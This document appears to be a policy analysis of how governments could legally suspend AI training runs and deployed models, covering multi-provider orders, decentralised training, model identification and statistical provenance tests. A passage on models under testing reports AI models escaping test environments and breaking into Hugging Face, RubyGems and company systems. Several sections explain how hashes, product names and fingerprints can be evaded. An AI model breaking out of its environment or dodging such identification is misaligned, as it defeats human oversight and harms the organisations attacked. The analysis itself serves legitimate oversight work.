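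Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the whole suspected network instead of visiting one site at a time, because newer training methods can tolerate the loss of individual sites.

No law seems to set out a procedure for serving several cloud providers together, so the official would have to write one into the orders. If the statute allows officials to require secrecy, each provider could receive the following text, with an annex that lists only its own part of the run:

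> 1. At 18:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, stop the job listed in the annex and block all access to its files. Do not act before then.
> 2. Until 18:00, tell only the staff who need to know about this order to carry it out.
> 3. By 18:10, send the duty officer every network address outside your data centres with which the job exchanged data in the previous 24 hours.

If paragraph 3 turns up a fourth provider, the duty officer can immediately send it the same order.

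Company A would get its own order at 18:00, requiring it to stop the run everywhere. The order should also require the company to list every site that has taken part and every place that holds a checkpoint. Company A could lie, but officials could compare its list with the addresses from the providers.

A common stop time delays the shutdown until the slowest provider is ready. That delay may be acceptable for a training run that has already lasted 130 days. But if Company A's machines were attacking hospitals, each provider should stop its part as soon as it received the order.

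### When one provider is abroad

Suppose Provider Z is in another country. This matters a great deal if Company A refuses to stop the job. It may not matter if Company A is in the country issuing the order and cooperates, because its engineers can stop the job on Provider Z's machines remotely.

Courts generally don't enforce the regulatory orders of foreign governments. Provider Z could choose to obey anyway, but it might break its contract with Company A by doing so, with no local law to protect it. The official's best option is probably to ask the government of Provider Z's country to issue its own order.

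Governments could speed this up by agreeing on rules like the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, but for suspending jobs instead of obtaining evidence. Provider Z's government might check only that the order was genuine, identified a particular job and had an early end date, and leave any dispute about the danger until after the stop. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further by letting its technical body pause a run itself, presumably at sites in every member country.

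Without such an agreement, the official may have to choose between stopping Providers X and Y now, while Provider Z continues alone, and waiting to stop all three together. If the foreign government needs three days, the whole run would do as much training during the wait as Provider Z could do alone in 18 days. If the danger comes from further training, stopping Providers X and Y immediately is much better.

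Waiting is meant to avoid warning Company A, which might then move its checkpoint out of reach. It protects less than it seems to, because Provider Z already has a copy of the model abroad. The official should still ask the foreign government to freeze that copy as soon as possible, because Company A could use it to restart the run in a third country.

### Runs with no controller

Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised run might have no obvious point where a government could intervene. The participants' machines would coordinate directly with each other, and the network would reorganise itself when some of them failed. But as of 2025, no training system was fully decentralised. Most still had a central server that synchronised the model or an organisation that managed the work.

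A training run spread across several providers can still leave several targets for an order, as Covenant-72B shows. The developer Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital currency. After each 20-minute period of training, the participants uploaded their changes to storage at the internet company Cloudflare. A program called a validator scored the changes and chose up to 20 sets, which every participant downloaded to update its copy of the model.

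| Who receives the order | What they could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser, or whoever runs the validator | Stop choosing changes, so there is no agreed next version | Every participant's copy of the model |
| The storage company | Block the files that participants exchange | The same copies, and any other storage the participants find |
| Whoever controls the payments, if anyone does | Stop paying participants | Volunteers, and participants with another source of money |
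| Large contributors and their cloud providers | Switch off their machines | Smaller contributors and replacements |
| The site that hosts checkpoints | Prevent new downloads from the site | Copies that people have already downloaded |

The validator is probably the best first target, because it determined which changes entered the shared model. An order to large contributors would work more slowly. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and the organisers kept more of them active than they needed so that others could quickly replace any who left. Lidin and colleagues do report, however, that low participation at one stage forced them to extend the training schedule.

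Large contributors may be fairly easy to find. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Cruz estimates would cost about $50 an hour to rent. Many participants therefore probably used commercial clouds, and officials could serve the order on those cloud providers.

It can be much harder to identify who controls the payments. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused Jacob Steeves, one of the network's founders, of keeping control over it. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Steeves had suspended payments to its projects. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he had no power to do so. He did not respond to Dare's claim that he effectively controlled the three-person group that approves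 network upgrades.

If Steeves is right, he could not obey an order to stop the payments, and it would be unfair to punish him for failing. If Dare is right, an order to the people who approve upgrades might work. Officials would need to find out which of them is right before an emergency. After the Tornado Cash ruling, they also could not count on sanctioning the payment software itself.

An order to stop a decentralised run may also come too late. The organisers of Covenant-72B put a checkpoint on the public site Hugging Face during training, according to Templar's *checkpoint one*. Anyone who downloaded it could have kept using or training it after the main run stopped.

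Kryś and colleagues argue that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay far behind the leading ones and society develops good enough defences. They also see benefits in decentralised training, such as wider access to AI and less concentration of power. This is a reasonable case for leaving today's small runs alone, but it would be weaker if one of them produced a model unusually good at something dangerous.

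Some decentralised projects have no single training run to stop. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes a 70-day contest on Bittensor in the summer of 2026 to improve a 10-billion-parameter model. Independent participants each started from the best checkpoint so far and trained a challenger, which became the new starting point if it predicted text better. The best checkpoint changed 203 times. An order to stop "the training run" would not clearly cover any of this, so an effective order would have to require the organisers to stop judging challengers and publishing the winners. Participants could still train the last winner further on their own machines.

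## Naming a model, its copies and its modified versions

Officials may learn of a danger only after training has finished. They then have to stop a model that can run in many places at once and that customers may have altered. The order must describe the model precisely enough for an engineer to recognise it, but still cover it if someone renames it or makes a small change.

### Why a product name is not enough

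Developers choose product names with customers in mind, and the names don't always correspond to particular weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company gave one underlying model two names because the safeguards differed. If the Commerce Department had named only Fable 5 in June 2026, the less restricted Mythos 5 could have stayed in service.

One name can also cover several models. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A cautious lawyer might read an order against "Claude Fable 5" as covering those answers too, although Commerce took no action against Opus 4.8.

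Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version of the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. The announcement calls this version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

Sometimes an order should still name the product. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the parts the developers had built around the underlying model for drawing out the behaviour. An order to suspend the underlying model would have cut off every other company using it.

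### Better identifiers

Four other identifiers are more useful than a product name, but each has its own gap.

| Identifier | Who can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version string, such as "claude-fable-5" | Anyone who serves the model or has its request logs | The same weights under a new string |
| Hashes of the weight files | Anyone who can read the files | A file with even a tiny change |
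| Record of the training run | The developer | Copies held by people who don't know where they came from |
| List of endpoints | The developer, clouds and network operators | New endpoints, internal use and stored files |

A version string is the text that a customer's software sends to choose a model. The developer can switch a string to different weights overnight, and a cloud provider may use its own string for the same model. An endpoint is the network address that receives requests.

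A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Identical files always produce the same code, and different files practically never do. At 16 bits per weight, Company A's one-trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, not counting the extra data in a checkpoint. A program that reads 2 gigabytes a second could check it in about 17 minutes. But if someone slightly changes one weight or saves the weights in another file format, the code changes completely even though the model behaves as before. Encrypting the files also changes the code.

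The training record is the hardest of the four identifiers to evade, because renaming or altering a model doesn't change where it came from. Only the developer can use it reliably, so an order to the developer can define the model by its training run and list the other identifiers in an annex. Cloud providers and hosting sites need the annex more than the definition. Outsiders can sometimes recognise an altered copy with a provenance test, which checks statistically whether one model was derived from another.

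### Which modified versions to cover

Which copies and modified versions an order should cover depends on the source of the danger. If safeguards around a service have failed, as with Fable 5, a copy behind different safeguards may be harmless. If the danger is an ability in the weights, such as skill at breaking into hospital computers, a version that keeps most of those weights probably keeps the ability. The table applies to dangers in the weights.

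| Relative of the model | How someone makes it | Should the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Copying the files | Yes |
| Compressed copy | Storing the weights less precisely, or removing some | Yes |
| Fine-tuned version | Training the weights further | Yes, with exceptions for narrow uses |
| Merge | Combining the weights with another model's | Yes, until tests show that the ability is gone |
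| Distilled model | Training another model on the outputs | Only if the addressee made it |
| Successor | Training a new model from scratch | No, but the developer should test it first |

Compression makes a model easier to hide. Storing the weights of Company A's model in 4 bits each instead of 16 shrinks the model from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, often with little loss of ability. The compressed version fits in the memory of one server with eight H100 chips, while the original needs at least four such servers.

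Fine-tuned versions can be more dangerous than the original. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a customer could undo the training that makes a model refuse requests about chemical weapons. A customer can also add a dangerous ability by accident while improving the model for legitimate work. But these customers range from individuals to large corporations, and many depend on harmless versions. If a hospital has fine-tuned Company A's model to summarise discharge letters, and the service accepts only letters from the hospital's own records, the order could exempt that service by name.

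Some fine-tuned versions consist of a small file of adjustments, called an adapter, that works only with the original weights, so blocking those weights disables all of their adapters.

In the simplest kind of merge, a program averages two models' weights, so 0.50 and 0.60 become 0.55. The target might contribute nine tenths of the result or one tenth, and nobody can predict the share at which the ability at issue disappears. An order is therefore safer if it covers every merge at first and releases those that pass a test.

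Outsiders can distil a model by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. Text written by models is also common on the internet, so an order covering every model trained on the target's outputs would include some whose developers didn't know they had used those outputs. The order can cover the models Company A itself trained on the target's outputs, because Company A knows which they are.

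A developer can most easily get around an order by switching to a successor model. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit warns that companies can say they have shut down one model and are using a different one. The new one may be better at the same dangerous task. Banning all of a developer's future models would be excessive, but the order can require the developer to repeat the test that revealed the danger before it offers a new model to anyone.

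### Three legal definitions of a modified model

Drafters could borrow a definition from existing law, but legislators and officials wrote the main ones to assign regulatory duties. Those definitions can give strange results in a suspension order.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had the most suitable definition. It applied to "covered models", which included models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Pistillo and Villalobos list what the bill counted as a "covered model derivative":

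- an unmodified copy
- a copy with changes after training other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

A copy with more fine-tuning than that counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their covered models and any derivatives they controlled, so it was written with something like a suspension in mind.

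Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties as its "provider" only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

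Suppose Company A finishes its new model after 150 days, at about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All 24,000 chips would take 50 days to do a third of that computation and 36 days to reach the limit in SB 1047.

| Change to Company A's finished model | Under SB 1047 | Under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to 4 bits | Derivative | Modifier does not become a provider |
| An afternoon of fine-tuning | Derivative | Modifier does not become a provider |
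| Fine-tuning for 40 days on 24,000 chips | New covered model | Modifier does not become a provider |
| Fine-tuning for 60 days on 24,000 chips | New covered model | Modifier probably becomes a provider |
| Distillation into a small model | Not a derivative | Separate model with its own developer |

Both approaches treat a heavily modified model as a new one. That makes sense for assigning duties, because whoever modified the model so heavily should be responsible for the result. But a suspension order that did the same would exempt the versions that someone had spent the most on improving. A drafter who borrows the SB 1047 list should therefore remove the upper limit on fine-tuning.

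The AI Act's term "substantial modification" is even less suitable. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it applies to AI systems, not models, and means an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance with the rules for high-risk uses, or a change in the system's intended purpose. A company could make a model much better at cyberattacks without making a "substantial modification" under this definition.

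The term can also be used only to compare a system with its own past. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act has no internal test for whether two systems existing at the same time are the same. He imagines a vendor selling airports two face-recognition systems built on the same open-source models, one faster than the other. Officials consider them the same system, but the vendor, who charges more for the faster one, disagrees. Ferrario would compare the systems' purposes and how well they meet commitments such as accuracy and fairness. That could help a buyer, but it would mislead someone trying to stop a model, since a tutoring service and a hacking tool may run the same weights.

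### What Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The power closest to a suspension order is in Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request a developer to:

- comply with certain duties, such as those on documentation
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU
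- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model"

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for not complying with a request.

To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model and its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Article 93 doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal. The Commission may instead start a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. Developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Those rules normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

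Article 93 refers only to "the model" and doesn't mention copies or derived models. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models. By analogy, withdrawing a model would mean ending new supply, and recalling it would mean disabling copies that customers already have. For a model that runs only on its developer's machines, both would mean cutting off European users. For published weights, a recall would require the developer to disable files on other people's computers, which it can't do.

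The third power also applies only to the EU market, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training it, using it internally and selling it elsewhere.

### Models that are still being tested

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. Such a model is an obvious candidate for suspension, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to it before release.

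Several provisions suggest that the EU AI Act doesn't cover models before their release. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release, and Article 2(6) excludes models made and used solely for scientific research. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models in testing.

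The Commission takes a broader view, telling Tech Policy Press that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Requiring a report on that incident would make little sense if the Act did not cover testing.

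Recital 97 of the Act gives some support to this view. It exempts a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. A model that breaks into other companies' computers may well fail the second condition. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released publicly may still be covered. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the arguments on both sides and considers the question open.

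Whether the Commission can overcome the research exclusions may depend on what counts as the same model. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident. If a model like that is an early checkpoint of one that its developer later sells, the Commission can treat both as stages in one lifecycle. If it is a separate model that the developer never meant to sell, the exclusions are harder to overcome.

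The Commission has a good case that developers must assess risks during training, since assessing them only at release would be too late. Its case for withdrawing a model that was never on the market is much weaker. Requiring the developer to reduce the risk would be more appropriate, and Pandit suggests this could include restricting internet access until the safety problems are addressed. But the Commission can't require that either if the Act doesn't cover the model.

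No formal investigation had opened by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. They said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. If so, the Commission could fine the companies without deciding whether it can withdraw an unreleased model.

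### Published weights

An order can require a hosting site to remove a model's files and reject new uploads with the same hashes. It can also require companies to stop offering the model as a ready-made service. Officials can usually find these companies because they advertise to customers.

People who have already downloaded a model's weights are much harder to find. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on a file-sharing network, although Meta had provided them only to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people continued to share them. Legislators could make it illegal to run a particular model, and careful companies would obey, but someone determined to misuse it would need only a compressed copy and a suitable server. Renting a server with eight H100s costs $24 an hour, at $3 per chip.

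Taking down a model's files is still worthwhile soon after publication, when few people have them. Later, an order to the largest hosts and services mainly reduces casual use. Williams and colleagues expect that rules will be needed to make the original developers limit the risks from later modifications. Developers who publish weights have to do most of that work before release.

### How far the Tornado Cash ruling applies

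US officials might instead try to put a published model on a sanctions list, as they did with Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that pools users' deposits to hide who paid whom. OFAC sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Much of the service consisted of small programs on a blockchain, and in 2020 its developers had permanently given up the ability to change or remove many of them.

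Six users of Tornado Cash sued, and in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury (2024), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that OFAC could not block its unchangeable programs. The sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the programs were not property because nobody could own them or exclude anyone else from using them. Even after the sanctions, anyone with an internet connection could use them. The court left it to Congress to update the law, and the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

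Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash programs in that their developer can't take them back. But an individual copy looks more like property under the court's test, because whoever holds it can delete it or refuse to share it. Weights also do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, whereas the Tornado Cash programs ran on a network of computers that no single party could switch off. An order can almost always name whoever controls the chips, even if an AI system has rented them for itself.

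The ruling also interpreted a single sanctions law. If Congress authorised orders to stop running a model, a court would not have to decide whether the weights were property. Under the existing law, the government would also have to show a foreign interest in the weights, and a publisher might claim that they are "informational materials", trade in which the law protects. Van Loon is therefore a strong reason not to sanction a published model as if it were someone's property, but it wouldn't prevent an order to a particular company to stop running one.

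### An order against Company A's previous model

Suppose Company A sells its previous model as "Harbour 3", and tests show that it is unusually good at breaking into hospital computers. The company trained it in job 5120. An order to Company A could read:

A sample order defines "the model" as all weights that Company A produced in training job 5120, including every checkpoint, under any name. Annex 1 lists the names, version strings, file hashes and endpoints now in use. By 18:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, the recipient must stop running the model and every compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of it on all machines the recipient controls, but may continue the services in Annex 2. The recipient must also stop running any other model if the model generated more than a tenth of its training data, and must not use the model's outputs for any further training. Before offering a new model to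 customers, the recipient must run the test in Annex 3 and send the Department the result. If the recipient finds a name, copy or endpoint that is missing from Annex 1, it must tell the duty officer within two hours.

Annex 2 would list the hospital's letter-summarising service. The one-tenth limit in paragraph 3 is arbitrary, but Company A's engineers can check it against their records. Before signing, the official should find out whether Harbour 3 generated more than a tenth of the training data for Company A's new model, because if it did, the company would have to stop running the new model too.

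The two clouds that offer Harbour 3 need their own orders, because Company A may be unable to switch it off there. A cloud can't trace weights back to job 5120, so its order should list the version strings and endpoints that the cloud uses. It should also cover every customised version whose records list Harbour 3 as the base model. If Company A has let customers download the weights to their own servers, each of those customers needs an order as well. The quickest way to find them is to require Company A to hand over its customer list.

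## Proving that a running system is the named model

An order can list Harbour 3's names, version strings and file hashes, but a company that copied the model may have changed all of them. Suppose officials suspect that Lantern, a chatbot offered by a hosting firm called Company B, runs on Harbour 3's weights, but Company B says it trained Lantern itself. How well officials can check that claim depends on whether they can get the weight files, watch the model's internal workings, or only question the chatbot as a customer would.

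### Comparing the files

If the engineers have Company B's files, they should start by comparing hashes. A hashing program such as SHA-256 computes a code of 256 binary digits from a file, and even a tiny change to the file alters about half of those digits. A mismatch therefore proves only that two files differ somewhere, and Lantern could still be Harbour 3 with a single weight rounded differently.

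Developers usually split a large model into many files, so if Company B changed only one layer, most of the file hashes would still match. If it added an adapter, which is a separate file, the hashes of the original weight files would still match. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight slightly, so none of the hashes would match.

Even a full match doesn't prove that Lantern uses those files. Company B might keep a copy of Harbour 3 for comparison and run Lantern on a different model. An engineer has to check which files the serving software has loaded.

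### When someone has changed the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether one model's weights were derived from another's, even if they have since been altered. The test relies on the random numbers that training starts from. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small components with their own weights. Reordering the units doesn't change the model's answers, as long as each unit keeps its connections. In two models trained from separate random starts, similar units would be in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's positions.

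The basic version is a permutation test, which means that it compares the real order of the units with random ones:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random, moving their connections with them, and measure the similarity again.
3. Do this 99 times.
4. Count how many of the shuffled versions are at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled one was.

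If the models are unrelated, the real order is one more random order, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of beating all 99 shuffles. This is a p-value of 0.01, the probability of getting a result at least this strong when the models are unrelated.

Smaller p-values would take many more shuffles, so the researchers also devised a test that needs no shuffling. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the partners are in the same positions, and calculates the p-value with a formula. Combining the results from all the layers can produce a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

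Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models with the same architecture and found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the tests did not link the two. The tests are therefore unlikely to link a rival's model to Company A's just because both were trained on the same web pages.

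The shortcut also helped trace Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral that someone leaked on Hugging Face in 2024. The test linked it to Meta's Llama 2 70B with a p-value too small to store. Comparing Llama 2 70B with the later Llama 3.1 70B gave a p-value of 0.57, which is no evidence of a link.

These tests require both models to have the same architecture and assume that nobody has disguised the weights. A further test avoids both limits by comparing how the models' units respond to the same text. Meta made two smaller models by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and this test identified which layers Meta had kept. Its results have no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they behaved as valid p-values should.

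All of these tests classify a distilled model as independent, because its training starts from its own random weights. If Company B trained Lantern from scratch on Harbour 3's answers, Lantern's weights would not show this, and officials would need the company's training records to prove it.

The tests also can't show whether one model was derived from another or both were derived from a third. Suppose Company A built Harbour 3 from a public model, and Company B fine-tuned the same public model to make Lantern, a model for a tutoring service. The test would correctly report that Harbour 3 and Lantern are related, although Company B had never used Harbour 3. Officials should therefore ask Company A where Harbour 3's starting weights came from before they test anyone else's model.

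### How much different changes matter

Other tests examine a model while it runs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gives a model 200 short texts and records how strongly each layer changes the numbers passing through it. A derived model shows nearly the same pattern as its source. In a trial on 56 models from seven families, the test correctly sorted all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs.

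An older method called REEF, which compares the models' internal numbers directly, also found every related pair in Tang and colleagues' experiment, but it labelled all 672 unrelated pairs as related too. The researchers suggest this happened because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. An official therefore can't rely on a test's detection rate without also knowing how often the test labels unrelated models as related.

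In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) instead measure how a model's internal state shifts when it reads a harmful request rather than a harmless one. They matched all 76 modified models in their main test to the right family. Both papers report scores for how similar a model remains to its source after different changes, with 1 meaning identical.

| Change to the model | Average similarity in Tang and colleagues | Range of similarity in Xu and Sheng |
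|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights in fewer bits | 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Adding an adapter | Not reported separately | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | Over 0.99 | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Pruning (removing some weights) | 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| *Unrelated models, for comparison* | *0.25* | *Below 0.1* |

The two columns use different scales and different models, and Xu and Sheng compared their pruned model with other modified versions rather than with the original. Even so, the lowest figures for related models are clearly above those for unrelated ones. If Lantern is a merged or altered copy of Harbour 3, an engineer with access to its internals has a good chance of showing it.

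### With only a chat window

Company B may refuse to let anyone in, or may be abroad. Officials can then only send Lantern questions and study its answers.

Measuring only how similar two models' answers are can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, a programming model, differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' predictions did. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore measure similarity against a baseline. They send the suspect model and its possible parent thousands of short fragments that have no obvious next word and count how often the two choose the same next token. They then repeat the count between the suspect model and each of several control models known to be unrelated to it.

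Suppose Lantern matches Harbour 3 on 45% of 3,000 fragments and the closest control model on 30%. A gap that large is almost certainly not due to chance, but a gap between 31% and 30% easily could be. The test finds a link only if the suspected parent beats every control by a statistically significant margin.

With 3,000 fragments per model, 90% to 95% of the links the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. The experiments covered over 600 models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. Sending more fragments found more of the real links but also produced more false ones, because the test began to detect faint resemblances between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the links reported in the more varied of the two collections were correct. If Lantern is a medical chatbot, the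 controls should include other medical models, or Lantern may look related to Harbour 3 only because both answer medical questions.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) retested next-token agreement on larger models. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated model pairs, the method detected only 19.4% of related pairs. Chat services add hidden text to each message, which can change the next word a model produces. When every model received the text fragments in the same plain format, the detection rate rose to 81.6%. The retest used only the agreement rate, without the control models, so it may underrate the original method.

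Stemma, the researchers' own test, is less sensitive to wording because it uses multiple-choice questions. To check Lantern, an official would:

1. Give Harbour 3 about 3,000 exam questions, showing the possible answers to each in several different orders.
2. Keep the questions on which it confidently picks the same wrong answer in most of the orders.
3. Remove those on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake, and choose the best 40 of the rest.
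4. Put the 40 questions to Lantern, each in four orders, and count how many of its 160 answers repeat Harbour 3's mistakes.

A teacher uses the same reasoning when she suspects two pupils of copying. Shared correct answers prove little, but many shared odd mistakes are hard to explain without copying. With the small models in the study, choosing the questions took under five minutes and checking a suspect model took 38 seconds.

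On 770 pairs from the same seven families that Tang and colleagues used, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues then imitated how companies deploy models by adding standing instructions, assigning roles such as teacher, supplying extra documents, and changing the randomness of the models' output. Over 1,260 pairs, the detection rate was 93.5%. These pairs were probably easier to identify, because the researchers changed the settings around each model but not its weights.

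The 770 pairs included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models, but Zhang and colleagues broke down the results only by the type of source model. The rate was 91.8% when the source had completed only its first long training run, and 85.7% when it had also been trained to follow instructions. An official therefore can't tell from the study how often Stemma would miss a merged copy of Harbour 3. The "distilled" models also started from the source's own weights and were then trained on another model's answers, so their inclusion doesn't show that Stemma would recognise a new model trained only on Harbour 3's outputs.

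Stemma assumes the host isn't trying to hide. It also needs Harbour 3's internal scores for each possible answer, so Company A has to help. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and a leading model would make far fewer mistakes on the same exam. A harder exam may solve that problem, since one worked almost as well in the study.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A test with a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false accusations. If officials test 10,000 online services, 50 of which run Harbour 3, they should expect to wrongly flag about 100 of the other 9,950.

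| | Services | Flagged by the test | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Harbour 3 | 50 | About 44 | About 6 |
| Running something else | 9,950 | About 100 | About 9,850 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 144 | About 9,856 |

Fewer than a third of the flags are right. If the government shut down all 144 flagged services, it would cut off about 100 companies that don't run the model and still miss six copies of it. Services that don't run the model far outnumber those that do, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces more wrong flags than right ones. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if at least about one in 90 of the services tested runs the model.

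The real figures could be worse. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off for each result using the same pairs on which they measured it, whereas an official has to choose one in advance. At most six of their 672 unrelated pairs can have been wrongly flagged, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were 2%, the test would wrongly flag about 199 services, and fewer than a fifth of the flags would be right. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because an unrelated model that happened to share Harbour 3's mistakes would probably share them again.

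Nikolić and colleagues' figure of 90% to 95% has the same problem, because it depends on which models they tested. In the larger of their two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derived from another. The share of correct flags would be far lower in a search where only one service in 200 was a true match.

Officials can reduce false matches by testing fewer services. Suppose Company A's customer list and other leads narrow the search to 100 services, including all 50 that run Harbour 3. The same test would still find about 44 of the 50, and would probably flag at most one service that doesn't run Harbour 3.

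### Using the order of the training data

A developer can get much stronger evidence through an interface if it kept a record of the order in which it trained on its data. Models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a suspect model predicts a sample of the developer's training texts, and checks whether it predicts the later ones better. Because developers normally shuffle their data at random, an unrelated model could show this pattern only by chance, and the researchers can calculate exactly how likely a pattern that strong would be.

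The test gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models in the study. If officials flagged only results below 10⁻⁸, they should expect to accuse almost none of the 9,950 innocent services. They would still find roughly 43 of the 50 guilty ones, if those resembled the models in the study. The test also showed that a public model researchers often use was almost certainly trained on a different version of its data than its documentation states.

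The method might also distinguish a copy of the named model from a different model built on the same base. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that it works on a single phase of training. If Company A built Harbour 3 from a public model, officials could run the test with only the texts from Company A's own phase. A tutoring service's model built from the same public model would not have been trained on those texts.

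The pattern is faint, so the test needs a lot of text, from 100,000 tokens for one family of models to 5 million for others. It works best when the service provides the probability of each word, although the researchers could also estimate this from ordinary answers. Company A would have to share at least part of its training record, which it may consider a trade secret. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well the method would work on one with a trillion.

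If officials have only text that a suspect model wrote, such as messages sent during an attack, the evidence is weaker. One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another gave a typical p-value of 0.0014 from just 640 tokens, but requires retraining the last part of the developer's model on reshuffled data. Testing thousands of models at that threshold would still produce several false accusations.

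### Planted fingerprints and hardware attestation

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release, usually by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. If Lantern gave Harbour 3's secret answer, Company B would find it hard to explain why. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, point out that resemblance can usually support only a probable conclusion, whereas a planted mark is deliberate evidence. They call planted marks watermarks and reserve "fingerprint" for a model's natural features, so an order should describe the intended method.

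Planted fingerprints don't reliably survive later changes to the model. In Xu and Sheng's comparison, one method's fingerprint still produced the secret answer in 52.1% of 48 modified models, and another's did in 58.3%. A wrong answer is therefore only weak evidence that a service isn't running the model, though a correct answer is strong evidence that it is. The fingerprint must also be planted before the model spreads.

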